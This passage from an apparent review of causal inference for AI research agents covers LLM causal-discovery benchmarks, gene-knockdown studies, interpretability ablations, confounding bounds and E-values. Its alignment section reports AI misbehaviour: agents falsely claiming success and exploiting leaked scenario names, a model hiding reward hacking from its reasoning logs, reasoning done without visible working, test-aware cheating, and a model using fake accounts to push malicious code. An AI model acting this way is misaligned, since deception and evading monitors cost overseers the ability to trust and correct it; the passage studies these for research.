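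The simple rule picks the variable with the most undirected lines and sets it 3 units above its average. It then draws an arrow to each neighbour whose average moves by more than 0.5. This raised PC's score by 29 points, so the interventions provided useful information.

Neither language model benefited from interventions. Only about a third of the arrows the models drew were correct, the same proportion as in the random graphs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored higher without interventions at five of the six difficulty levels. Deb and colleagues tested two of those differences, and neither was statistically significant.

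Sonnet's lead over PC on observational data is also less impressive than it looks, because the score rewards guessing by giving no credit for a correct line without an arrowhead. PC drew few arrows and got 82.6% of them right, while Sonnet drew many more and got 38.9% right. A scientist who wanted to act on a causal claim might well prefer PC's smaller set of arrows.

The study cannot fully separate poor choices of experiment from misread results. When the models had tools for calculating correlations and testing independence, they ran more tests and fewer interventions, and their scores with interventions fell to 28.0% and 18.8%. This suggests that they chose their next steps poorly. To separate the two explanations for the main results, Deb and colleagues could use PC to analyze the models' experiments and have the models interpret experiments chosen by PC's rule. If PC did well with the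 models' experiments, that would mean the models had misread them.

Deb and colleagues describe the results as an audit of the benchmark itself. Eight puzzles per level are enough to detect broad trends but not to rank similar methods. They tested only two models, each with one prompt design, so their conclusions may not apply to other models or prompts. Random guessing is unusually successful because the graphs are dense. In a sparser set, random graphs scored 16.9%.

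The models also had to read the data as text and could not run code. A research agent with a programming environment could run PC itself.

### Experiments with misleading feedback

Both of these tests provide clean measurements. *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) adds hidden confounders, selection bias and measurement error. An agent designs a drone by deciding how strongly to protect each of seven components. It can test 200 drones in up to ten batches before submitting a final design, which the game tries on 1,000 drones.

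In one family of games, bad weather can destroy a drone's antenna, but a working antenna gives off signals that help enemies find the drone. Many survivors therefore have damaged antennas. The agent sees damage only on survivors, so it may decide to strengthen the antenna, which makes the drone easier to find.

Claude Opus 4.5, the best of 30 models, averaged a survival rate of 68.0% across 14 scenarios. Leaving the starting design unchanged gave 49.0%, and the best possible designs would achieve 78% to 85%. More reasoning did not reliably help. GPT-5.5 scored 66.8% at its standard reasoning setting and 65.4% at its highest.

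Part of the shortfall may come from uninformative experiments. Chen and colleagues calculated the best designs from the hidden causal model, not from what an agent could learn by testing 200 drones. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a design with 68% survival from one with 80% survival, an agent would need to test about 200 drones of each design. It could learn more from its 200 drones by varying all seven components at once, with half of the drones at each setting of each component. Even then, it would reliably detect only effects of nearly 20 percentage points or more. Testing a strong search algorithm with the same 200 drones would show how much an agent could have learned, but the paper does not include this comparison.

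The evidence that agents misread what they saw is clearer. When Chen and colleagues removed the selection bias, average survival rose from 63.8% to 72.5%. In 9.7% of the antenna games, an agent tried a suitably weak antenna and then submitted a stronger one. In 39 sessions across the study, an agent claimed success although its design fell clearly short of the target. GLM-4.7 did so before seeing the final result, which was 50.1% against a target of 75%.

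The evidence on whether agents learn more by choosing their own experiments is mixed. When the experiments were random and a model only analysed the results, survival averaged 57.5%, which was lower than the better agents achieved but higher than the weakest did. In 74.4% of the antenna games, an agent tried at most two values for at least one component. Chen and colleagues count this as too little exploration, but a well-planned experiment can use just two values per component.

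A good final design did not show that the agent understood the cause. Other language models graded the written reports and gave only 5% to 7% of sessions any credit for causal reasoning. Understanding the cause did seem to help a design keep performing well in the final trial. Among agents whose test drones survived 75% to 85% of the time, those with the correct mechanism did 3.0 points better in the final trial than in testing, while the rest did 4.5 points worse. Luck may explain the drop, because an agent that picks the best of several small batches will usually pick one that was partly lucky.

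Some agents bypassed the experiments by using the scenarios' names, which the game's software originally revealed and some of which gave away the trap. Survival averaged 18.5 points higher on trials where an agent repeated the name in its report than it did after Chen and colleagues hid the names. The main results come from the corrected version.

Newer models may do better. None of these three studies tested GPT-6 Astra, which was far better than GPT-5.5 at recognising unidentifiable effects in the CausalDS exams.

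### Knocking down genes in real cells

Biologists can use the gene-editing technology CRISPR to reduce the activity of hundreds of genes, one at a time. In *CausalBench*, Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues (2022) used two datasets from such experiments, with more than 300,000 cells in total, to compare conventional algorithms for learning causal graphs. The experimenters had already chosen the interventions, so a poor result could not be due to an algorithm choosing interventions badly.

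Nobody knows the true graph, so the benchmark checks predictions against cells withheld from the algorithms. If an algorithm predicts an arrow from gene A to gene B, the benchmark measures how far B's activity shifts when A is knocked down. It also estimates how many effects the algorithm missed.

Algorithms that used the interventions did no better than those that used only undisturbed cells. GIES, for example, did not outperform GES, the observational algorithm it extends to interventional data. This contradicts theory and results on artificial data.

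Interventions had helped in a smaller test on data from real cells. *Voting-based integration algorithm improves causal network learning from interventional and observational data* reanalysed the protein-signalling data that Blom and Mooij discuss. The analysis detected more of the links in the consensus diagram when an interventional experiment replaced one of the two observational ones. But this was a single comparison, and it treated the diagram as correct even though the diagram is disputed.

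A public contest then changed the CausalBench result. Chevalley, Sackett-Sanders and colleagues (2023), in *The CausalBench challenge*, report that several entries improved as they received more interventions. The table shows the average shift behind each method's predicted arrows in one cell line, where higher is better:

| Method | With 25% of the interventions | With all of them |
|---|---|---|
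| Mean Difference (new) | 0.401 | 0.590 |
| Guanlab (new) | 0.354 | 0.495 |
| BetterBoost (new) | 0.345 | 0.447 |
| SparseRC (new) | 0.291 | 0.357 |
| DCDI-G (older) | 0.175 | 0.183 |
| GIES (older) | 0.153 | 0.155 |

The older algorithms had failed to use the information in the interventions. Some of them could not handle hundreds of genes at once, so the researchers had to split the genes into groups. A gene in one group could then be a hidden confounder for genes in another.

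Mean Difference is the most successful method by this measure, and also the simplest. For each pair of genes, A and B, it takes B's average activity in cells where A was knocked down and subtracts B's average in undisturbed cells. It then ranks the pairs by the size of the difference. An analyst would make the same comparison in a randomised trial.

Mean Difference has an advantage in this contest because the benchmark scores methods on almost exactly what this method calculates. Neither the benchmark nor Mean Difference distinguishes direct effects from indirect ones. Mean Difference also cannot identify the effects of a gene that nobody has knocked down. The contest therefore shows that algorithms can use interventions to find which genes affect which others, but not that they can recover the causal graph.

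The gap between simulated and real data remained in November 2026. *Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference* (Sprengel and Velten, 2026) tested six methods, including Mean Difference. In clean simulations with ten genes, two sophisticated causal methods, AVICI and DCDI, scored 0.92 and 0.90 on a version of F1 weighted toward precision. Mean Difference scored 0.80, and a method that made no explicit use of interventions scored 0.53. Because the true graph was known, these scores show clearly that interventions helped.

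Adding realistic measurement noise removed the advantage of AVICI and DCDI. Mean Difference did best in simulations with 40 genes and this noise, and it also tended to score highest on real melanoma cells. When Sprengel and Velten used all 221 genes from the melanoma data, no two methods' graphs shared more than 4.8% of their combined arrows. At most one of those graphs can be close to the truth, even though every method received data from the same experiments.

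## Observational and experimental evidence in alignment research

Alignment research studies whether AI systems behave as their developers intend, and these systems are much easier to experiment on than cells. An agent that has a language model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, can set any internal value, run the model again in seconds and see everything that changes. As McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Hydra Effect*, this is almost the opposite of ordinary causal analysis, because researchers know the whole causal graph, but it has an enormous number of parts and most of them have no obvious meaning.

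Many agents lack this access. An agent that has only conversation logs, benchmark scores or a model's published answers is in the same position as CoDaS with its survey records.

### Reading an activation and changing it

As a language model processes a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple formula trained to predict a property of the prompt from these numbers. *H-Probes* (2026) applied probes to models that were navigating tree diagrams. The probes recovered each point's depth in the tree and the distance between two points. The probes also detected a similar signal when the models solved school mathematics problems.

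A successful probe shows that the activations contain some information, but the model may not use it. The prompt is a common cause of the activations and the answer, so part of the activations can be associated with the answer without affecting it. For example, a probe could detect that a sum is written in French, even if the model would give the same answer in English. To find out whether the information matters, an agent has to change the activations while keeping the prompt the same. *H-Probes* deleted the part of the activations that its probes read and found some evidence that the models used tree structure on mathematics problems.

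Even deleting a feature from a model to test its effect can mislead, because the deletion may damage other features that correlate with it. Models usually represent a feature as a direction in the space of activations. If the directions for two features have a cosine similarity of 0.6, deleting the first also weakens the second by 0.6², or 36%. An agent might then attribute to the first feature an effect that the second one causes.

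### When other components compensate

Researchers often delete a component of a model to find out how important it is, a method called ablation. McGrath and colleagues did this to a 7-billion-parameter model, using 1,209 prompts that asked for facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. The model gives every possible next word a score, and each layer adds to or subtracts from that score. The researchers could therefore compare how much a layer contributed directly to the leading answer's score with how much that score fell when they replaced the layer's output with its output for an unrelated prompt.

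The researchers expected ablating a layer to lower the leading answer's score by at least as much as the layer had contributed, because later layers would also lose an input they relied on. For most layers and prompts, the score fell by less. In one example, when they ablated an attention layer, which moves information between words, a later attention layer contributed more. Late layers of a different type, which normally lower the leading answer's score, also lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle of the network, where they restored about 70% of the lost score.

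The 2003 theorem relies on near-cancellations like this one, but here it occurs in an experiment. If deleting a layer removes its contribution of 2.0 to the score and other layers restore 1.4, the score falls by only 0.6. That is the correct total effect of deleting the layer, but an agent that took it for the layer's contribution to the working model would underestimate that contribution by more than a factor of three.

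Two quite different mechanisms can produce the same result:

| Mechanism | Score in the intact model | Score after deletion | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A backup becomes active | 2.0 + 0 = 2.0 | 0 + 1.4 = 1.4 | 0.6 |
| A counterweight disappears | 2.0 − 1.4 = 0.6 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0.6 |

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) attributes apparent self-repair to counterweights, which are later components that already oppose an earlier one in the intact model and stop opposing it when it is deleted. An agent can distinguish this from actual self-repair by measuring the later component before deleting anything.

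The measured effect also depends on the size of the change. In the counterweight example, suppose the opposition is always 70% of the component's output. Setting that output to zero lowers the score by 0.6. If the output averages 1.5 across prompts, replacing it with the average lowers the score by 0.15. Researchers call both methods ablation, so an agent should report the value it substituted.

Both mechanisms seem to occur in practice. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) took a small model, Pythia-410M, and removed ten retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text, one at a time. As more heads were removed, backup components contributed more, and the components that had suppressed copied words almost completely stopped doing so. Blocking only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to selected backups did not produce the same response, so the backups must have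 been reacting, at least partly, to something further along in the network.

One remedy is to delete several components at once. The often-studied model GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three, so testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) instead removes the main group of components first, then looks for others that became important only after the removal. It concludes that an explanation of a self-repairing model has to include how the model reorganises after damage.

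### Several explanations of the same network

Even unlimited experiments may not lead to a single explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits (subsets of a network's components) could reproduce the same behaviour, that one circuit could have several interpretations, and that several algorithms could match the same network under the field's causal tests.

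The function "exactly one of A and B is true" can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". These two algorithms have different intermediate steps, so an agent can try to tell which one a network follows by changing those steps. To do this, it must first decide which combination of activations represents each step, and different decisions can make different algorithms fit. This ambiguity arises because the usual tests of an explanation are too weak to leave only one, not because of missing data or confounding.

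A related problem in larger models is that a circuit found for one task may not be specific to that task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) extracted circuits for individual examples of several tasks. At the level of whole components, examples of the same task shared most of their circuit, and removing the shared part hurt accuracy more than removing a random set of the same size. But circuits for different tasks also consisted largely of the same components. Circuits made of individual neurons were more specific to a task, but less consistent from one example to the next. So if an agent shows that removing a circuit ruins a model's arithmetic, it should also test whether the removal harms other tasks, such as spelling.

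An agent can draw reliable conclusions from experiments on activations if it limits them to the effects of what it changed. For example, it can conclude that setting an activation to zero lowers the score of the correct answer by 0.6 on the tested prompts, but it needs further tests to conclude that the component stores the fact.

### Inferring how capabilities affect each other from leaderboards

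An agent without access to the weights might compare many models instead. Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues did this in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025), using the scores of more than 1,500 models on a public leaderboard's six benchmarks. They inferred three underlying capabilities in a causal order: general problem-solving affects instruction following, which affects mathematical reasoning.

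If that is right, a developer could improve a model's mathematics by training it to follow instructions better. The conclusion depends on several assumptions:

- Each benchmark score is a weighted sum of a few hidden capabilities.
- The capabilities affect each other linearly, without feedback.
- The remaining influences on each capability are independent and do not follow a normal distribution, much as in LiNGAM.
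- Once the analysis accounts for the base model, nothing else confounds the capabilities.

Each leaderboard entry is a fine-tuned version of a general-purpose model, called the base model. Accounting for the base model matters because a strong one raises every score, which makes it a confounder.

The last assumption is the hardest to defend. Two versions of the same base model differ in their fine-tuning data, and a developer who buys better instruction-following data may also buy better mathematics problems. Data quality would then be another confounder, and leaderboards rarely include it. Developers also choose which models to submit, and that selection may create correlations. Many entries are variations on one another, so 1,500 models provide less evidence than 1,500 independent ones would.

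A developer could test the claim that better instruction-following improves mathematics scores by fine-tuning copies of one base model, giving half of them extra examples of following instructions, and comparing their scores. This would reliably measure the effect of adding the examples, but not quite the effect of the capability itself. Nobody can set a capability directly, and the added examples might improve mathematics in another way, such as by teaching the model to write out its steps.

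### ChatGPT and emotional dependence

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab combined usage data with a randomised trial in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). The 28-day trial varied which version of ChatGPT people used and what they were told to use it for. In both the usage data and the trial, the heaviest users, such as the top tenth, showed more signs of emotional dependence and reported less social contact.

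The trial did not randomise how much people used ChatGPT. Participants chose for themselves, so the association with heavy use is observational in both halves of the study. Lonely people may talk to ChatGPT more, and people who were lonelier at the start did have worse outcomes at the end. The agreement between the two halves shows that the association is not limited to one dataset, but it leaves open whether heavy use causes dependence.

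The trial randomised whether people used voice or text. The study reports that voice was associated with better emotional well-being "when controlling for usage duration". Controlling for duration weakens the protection randomisation gives against confounding, because using voice or text may affect how long people use the model.

In an invented example, half the people assigned to voice and half of those assigned to text are lonely. Voice has no effect on well-being but makes everyone who uses it talk for a long time, while text users talk for a long time only if they are lonely. Among the long talkers, every text user is lonely but only half of the voice users are, so voice appears to improve well-being. Duration is a collider here because both voice and loneliness affect it. Comparing everyone assigned to voice with everyone assigned to text would correctly show no difference.

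To learn the effect of heavy use, researchers would have to change it, for instance by giving randomly chosen users a daily limit.

### A training accident at Google

Developers can also experiment on training, sometimes by mistake. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the reasoning that a model smaller than Argon wrote before answering. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as intended.

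Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the full safety report:

| | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about hacking in the written reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of hacking in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks the model did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Hacking seems to have increased under the penalty, but an agent that had only the reasoning logs would have seen 61% less talk of hacking and could have reported that the penalty worked. If the 26% rise reflects the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number that went unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46. The number mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80, so the word count also exaggerated the decline in openly discussed hacks.

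The logs were misleading because the penalty affected the measurement. What a model writes about a shortcut depends on whether it takes one and on whether training punishes writing about it. The written reasoning was a fairly good guide to the model's behaviour before the penalty, but the penalty changed that relationship, and a longer log would not have revealed the change.

Google could learn more about the cause than an outside agent could because it had the solutions as well as the reasoning. It also had a comparable run in which the training process had no access to the reasoning, and there the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the decline, but two single runs can differ by chance. Because the model was small, Google could repeat the experiment several times, giving the training process access to the reasoning in a randomly chosen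 half of the runs.

Outsiders often don't know when a model's written reasoning has accidentally influenced its rewards during training. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic found that a technical error had exposed about 8% of one model's written reasoning to the function that assigns rewards. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected two other models. If an outside agent found that a newer model discussed shortcuts less often than an older one, it could not tell whether the newer model took fewer shortcuts or had only learned not to mention them.

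AI models can also solve hard problems while leaving much of their reasoning out of the log. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing any working. The hardest would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the hardest that earlier models could solve this way.

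### What automated alignment researchers can change

Agents that do alignment research differ in what they can change. Many of the 936 agents in the experiment Maier summarised trained small language models, so they could vary the training and compare the results. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent with narrower access, which could send a model any prompt and read which internal features became active.

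Choosing a prompt is an intervention that an agent can easily randomise, but varying prompts cannot show which part of training made the model respond as it does. To find that out, the agent would have to retrain the model with something changed, which is affordable for small models but rarely for leading ones. The agent may therefore have to experiment on a small model and assume that a large one would respond to the change in the same way.

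Some automated researchers only read records of a model's behaviour and don't run experiments on it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic audited its model Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state reviewed records of its behaviour, and a judge then scored how strongly the model appeared to treat the situation as a test. The judge connected this suspicion to a specific choice in 43% of the records, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. However, cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimated how the suspicion changed the model's behaviour. The scores are closer to a measurement than to an intervention, because nobody removed the suspicion to see whether the model would choose differently.

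### Models that suspect a test

A model's suspicion that it is being tested limits what any experiment on it can establish. Randomisation gives a reliable answer about the conditions of the experiment, but if the model behaves differently when it suspects a test, that answer may not hold in ordinary use. A medical trial has a similar weakness when its volunteers differ from other patients, but most medicines do not work differently because a patient has guessed the purpose of the trial.

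AI models now commonly suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports a test in which a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. An agent could try to measure the effect of suspicion by comparing those cases with the rest, but at that rate 500 runs would include only about 20 without any sign of suspicion. The scenarios in those 20 might also be more realistic, which could itself affect behaviour.

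It is better to vary the suspicion. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening line stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour:

| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

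The newer model cheated less in both conditions, by 23 percentage points without the line and 46 with it. An evaluation that was obviously a test would therefore have made the improvement look twice as large. These results are tentative, since they come from a few days' work and a single task that peralice chose because it seemed likely to be revealing. The 34% may also understate cheating in ordinary use, because the model could have suspected a test even without the line.

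During an AISI test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better in tests, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of being tested explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Comparing old models with new ones cannot settle this, because both training and awareness of being tested changed between them. Researchers would need to keep the model the same and vary its awareness of being tested, either through the prompt or by altering the activations that represent that awareness. Altering the activations might also affect related features, such as general caution.

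A model's own explanation of its behaviour does not establish what caused it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, but gave invalid grounds. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore recommend treating harmful behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

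## How an agent should report what the data cannot settle

An agent often has to write up a correlation before anyone has run the experiment that would explain it. In an invented survey of 10,000 people, 4,000 use social apps late at night. Low mood affects 2,400 of these late users (60%) and 1,800 of the other 6,000 (30%). The agent can report the effect of late app use on mood in several forms, and the more informative ones are generally easier to get wrong.

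The agent can most safely report the association. Low mood is 30 percentage points more common among late users, with a 95% interval of 28 to 32 points. Intervals for differences in rates have a guarantee that holds whatever the distribution of the data, so the agent can state this without knowing anything about confounders. But a late user can't learn from it whether stopping would improve their mood.

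### Bounds that assume nothing about confounding

The average effect compares the rate of low mood if everybody used apps late with the rate if nobody did. The survey gives part of each rate, and the agent can let the rest take any value:

1. If everybody used apps late, the 40% who already do would contribute 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The other 60% could contribute anything from 0 to 0.60, so the rate would be between 0.24 and 0.84.
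2. If nobody used apps late, the 60% who already don't would contribute 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. The current late users could contribute anything from 0 to 0.40, so the rate would be between 0.18 and 0.58.
3. The effect is therefore at least 0.24 − 0.58 = −0.34 and at most 0.84 − 0.18 = 0.66.

The upper bound is the share of people with both late app use and low mood (24%) plus the share with neither (42%), or 0.66. The lower bound is that total minus 1, or −0.34. The interval is therefore always 1 wide, half the range possible before anyone collected data, and it always includes zero.

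To allow for sampling error, the agent needs to estimate only that one share. With 10,000 people, extending the interval by 0.014 at each end is enough, by Hoeffding's inequality. An interval built this way, here about −0.35 to 0.67, contains the true effect at least 95% of the time, whatever the confounders are.

This is compatible with Theorem 4 of Robins and colleagues, which rules out valid intervals that shrink to the true effect as the sample grows. The interval here is valid for every possible truth because it never shrinks in this way. It would still be 1 wide with records of every person alive.

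The bounds still rely on other assumptions. People must answer accurately, the sample must represent the population, and one person's app use must not affect another person's mood. Late app use must also have the same effect whether people choose it or are made to do it.

### Narrower bounds from named assumptions

An agent can narrow the interval by assuming something about the people it cannot observe under the other condition. The table shows the result for several assumptions, before allowing for sampling error:

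| Assumption | Possible effect |
|---|---|
| Nothing about confounding | −0.34 to 0.66 |
| Changing either group's app use would leave its rate of low mood between 20% and 70% | −0.10 to 0.40 |
| Late app use never improves anyone's mood | 0 to 0.66 |
| With the same app use, late users would have low mood at least as often as other people | −0.34 to 0.30 |
| The last two together | 0 to 0.30 |
| No confounding | 0.30 |

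Each result has a uniform guarantee if its assumption is true, because its limits depend only on simple rates and fixed numbers. An agent cannot tell from the survey whether the assumption is true. For example, contact with friends might improve some people's mood, which would violate the third assumption. An agent should state each assumption in the same sentence as the number that depends on it, so that a reader who rejects the assumption knows which number to ignore.

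The second row is a simple sensitivity analysis, which calculates how the answer changes with the amount of hidden confounding. *Simple yet sharp sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding* (Peña, 2022) describes a method that also requires the analyst to supply two parameters and makes no other assumptions. Its bounds can be tighter than those of an earlier method that needs three parameters.

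Conclusions from discovery algorithms need the same treatment. If an agent relies on strong faithfulness, it should name the assumption and state the value of λ. With 10,000 people and a single test, λ must be at least 0.032 to achieve the error rates used earlier. The claim would then begin "if no real dependence in this system is weaker than a correlation of 0.032", and an expert could judge whether that is believable.

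### How strong a confounder would have to be

An agent can also calculate how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to produce the whole association. Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced a popular measure of this, the E-value, in 2017. It uses the risk ratio, which in the survey is 60% divided by 30%, or 2. For a risk ratio RR above 1,

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)),

which gives 2 + √2, or 3.41. If a hidden confounder is equally strongly associated with late app use and with low mood, both risk ratios must be at least 3.41 for it to explain away the association.

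Chronic pain could be such a confounder. Suppose every late user has it, along with 29.3% of other people, so that it is 3.41 times as common among late users. Suppose low mood affects 60% of people with chronic pain and 17.6% of people without it, again a ratio of 3.41. Then even if app use had no effect, low mood would affect 60% of late users and 30% of other people, as in the survey.

A confounder with these ratios can explain the association only in such an extreme case. If 60% of late users and 17.6% of other people had chronic pain, the ratios would be the same, but confounding would produce a risk ratio of only 1.72. The two ratios need not be equal. If they are a and b, the largest risk ratio that confounding can produce is ab / (a + b − 1). A confounder ten times as common among late users could therefore explain the association if it raised the risk of low mood by a factor of 2.25.

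*Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* recommends reporting the E-value for the confidence interval as well as for the estimate. The lower end of the interval for the risk ratio is 1.91, which has an E-value of 3.23. The paper also recommends that researchers discuss specific confounders and compare the E-value with associations that they or others have measured.

Suppose the survey also recorded broken sleep, which affects 80% of late users and 20% of other people, a ratio of 4. Low mood affects 70% of people with broken sleep and 20% of people without it, a ratio of 3.5. Both ratios exceed the E-value of 3.41, so an unmeasured confounder about as strong as broken sleep could account for the whole association. A reader who saw the E-value without this comparison might think such a confounder unlikely.

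The main criticism of the E-value is that it only restates the risk ratio. Every study with a risk ratio of 2 has an E-value of 3.41, however many confounders it measured. *Are E-values too optimistic or too pessimistic?* (Sjölander and Greenland, 2022) argues that the E-value can therefore mislead in both directions. A high value may give false reassurance, since dozens of weak confounders can add up to a strong one. A low value may cause needless doubt, since adjusting for age and sex may already have removed much of the confounding from related variables.

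They tested this with records of 288,253 Swedish cancer patients, comparing psychiatric diagnoses between users and non-users of certain painkillers. They treated the 14 recorded characteristics as the only confounders, so adjusting for them gave the correct risk ratio, 1.15. The unadjusted ratio was 1.24, a bias of only 7%, and its E-value was 1.79. But the combined characteristics had a ratio of at least 9.93 with painkiller use and 261 with psychiatric diagnosis, because each figure is the most extreme ratio among all combinations of the 14 characteristics. Comparing these ratios with the E-value would have been misleading, since the confounding was far stronger than the E-value but produced only a small bias.

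Authors seldom use E-values to question their own findings. *Use of E-values for addressing confounding in observational studies* (Blum, Tan and Ioannidis, 2020) found 87 papers that reported E-values, and only 14 of them concluded that confounding probably threatened any of their main findings. The paper warns that easy automation may make the handling of confounding worse, which is a concern for agents because they can calculate an E-value in one line of code.

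Fixed thresholds are even worse. *Geotemporospatial and causal inference epidemiological analysis of US survey*, a study of cannabis and birth defects, states that researchers generally take E-values above 1.25 to indicate a causal effect. A risk ratio of about 1.04 is enough to produce an E-value of 1.25.

### Listing the graphs that remain possible

The sleep records also let an agent list specific rival explanations. Suppose that among people who sleep equally well, low mood is equally common in late users and others. The figures above are consistent with this: 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% gives the 60% rate among late users, and 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 20% gives the 30% rate among other people. Assume faithfulness, no hidden common causes, and that mood cannot affect app use or sleep because the survey measured it last. Two graphs fit:

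- **App use → sleep → mood.** Late app use breaks sleep, which lowers mood. The effect of app use on mood is 0.30.
- **App use ← sleep → mood.** People who sleep badly reach for their phones and also have low mood. The effect of app use on mood is 0.

The agent should report that the effect is either zero or about 0.30. With 10,000 people, sampling error widens these values into two intervals, from −0.02 to 0.02 and from 0.28 to 0.32. Ni separates this sampling uncertainty from uncertainty about which of the two graphs is correct. A hundred times as many people would make each interval ten times narrower, but both intervals would remain because the two graphs imply the same data.

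A single interval would be much less informative, because it would have to run from −0.02 to 0.32. *How long must an honest confidence interval be after causal discovery?* (Zhao, 2026) compares a single interval with a set of separate ones for linear models with normal noise and no hidden confounders. The analyst must know which pairs of variables might be directly connected, and that the outcome affects none of the other variables. If the analyst calculates a 95% interval under every candidate graph and reports them all, the combined set contains the true effect at least 95% of the time, whichever graph is true. The set's total length stays within a constant factor of the length of the interval that someone who knew the true graph would report. A single interval has no such limit, because it must also cover the gaps between the candidate effects.

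Zhao also works out which weak arrows cause the problem. Suppose the survey recorded whether each person's phone blocks social apps at night by default, which affects app use. The default setting will correlate with sleep if app use breaks sleep, but not if broken sleep causes app use, so the agent could use it to choose between the two graphs. If the setting influences few people, however, the agent could not tell the graphs apart, although their effects differ by 0.30, and any valid single interval would have to stay long. Zhao calls a weak arrow like this one, from the default setting to app use, malignant.

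If app use and sleep hardly affect each other, the two graphs imply almost the same effect of app use on mood, so confusing them usually does little harm. An agent that reports a causal graph could therefore flag the arrows on which its estimate depends.

If the agent attaches a probability to each arrow, it should also report the whole graphs. Suppose three causal orders of A, B and C are equally likely: A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. If earlier variables always affect later ones, then A → B, B → C and C → A each have a probability of two-thirds. A reader who accepted every arrow above 50% would get a loop that none of the three graphs contains.

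### Intervals that allow for the search

Agents that run a discovery algorithm may choose one graph and then report an ordinary 95% interval for an effect in it. That interval is too narrow, because the agent used the same data to choose the graph and to estimate the effect. *Valid Inference After Causal Discovery* (Gradu, Zrnic and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with unrelated variables, so every true effect was zero. With ten variables, the intervals excluded zero more than 5% of the time even with 10,000 observations. In such data, the algorithm draws an arrow only where chance has produced a noticeable correlation, which is also where the estimate is most exaggerated.

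One remedy is to divide the 5% error rate by the number of graphs the algorithm could have chosen. Three variables have 25 possible graphs, so each interval would be about 58% wider. Ten variables have roughly 4 × 10¹⁸, so each interval would be almost five times as wide. Gradu and colleagues instead add random noise to the scores used to choose the graph, so that the choice depends less on chance patterns in the data. The correction then does not depend on the number of graphs.

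Their guarantee covers the effect as the chosen graph defines it, which may not be the true effect. In the survey, an agent that chose the graph in which app use causes broken sleep would estimate the plain difference in low mood between users and non-users. The interval from 0.28 to 0.32 would be valid for that difference, but if broken sleep caused both app use and low mood, the true effect would still be zero.

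Chang, Guo and Malinsky (2024), in *Post-selection inference for causal effects after causal discovery*, aim at the true effect. Their method works as follows:

1. Run the PC algorithm many times, adding fresh random noise to the result of each independence test and using a lower threshold for detecting dependence.
2. Discard any output that is not a valid graph, for example because it contains a loop.
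3. Calculate an interval for the effect under every graph that the remaining outputs allow.
4. Report all of these intervals together.

If an agent repeats its search for the causal graph enough times with added noise, the noise should cancel the sampling error in at least one run, and that run should find the correct graph. In simulations with ten densely connected variables, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true effect less than 65% of the time. With suitable settings and enough runs, the combined set of intervals contained it at the intended rate. On 7,466 measurements of signalling proteins, 100 runs left six usable graphs and 22 estimates of one protein's effect on another, with a combined interval of 0.84 to 0.94.

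The guarantee is pointwise and assumes faithfulness and no hidden confounders. Chang and colleagues mention that if some graph left the effect unidentified, the method could return every number as a possible effect. That result would be valid but uninformative.

*Interpretable confidence regions for causal discovery* (Kang, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) adapts the same procedure to report uncertainty about the graph itself. It changes the test threshold to remove spurious variation between runs, which leaves far fewer candidate graphs while keeping good coverage in simulations.

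Choosing between even two graphs can make an interval cover the true effect less often than its stated rate. In one of Zhao's examples, a variable like sleep might either mediate the effect or confound it. If an analyst picked the graph that fitted its independence test better and reported that graph's 95% interval, worst-case coverage would be at most 89%. If the analyst kept one graph by default unless a test rejected it, worst-case coverage would be at most 73%.

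### When to make no claim

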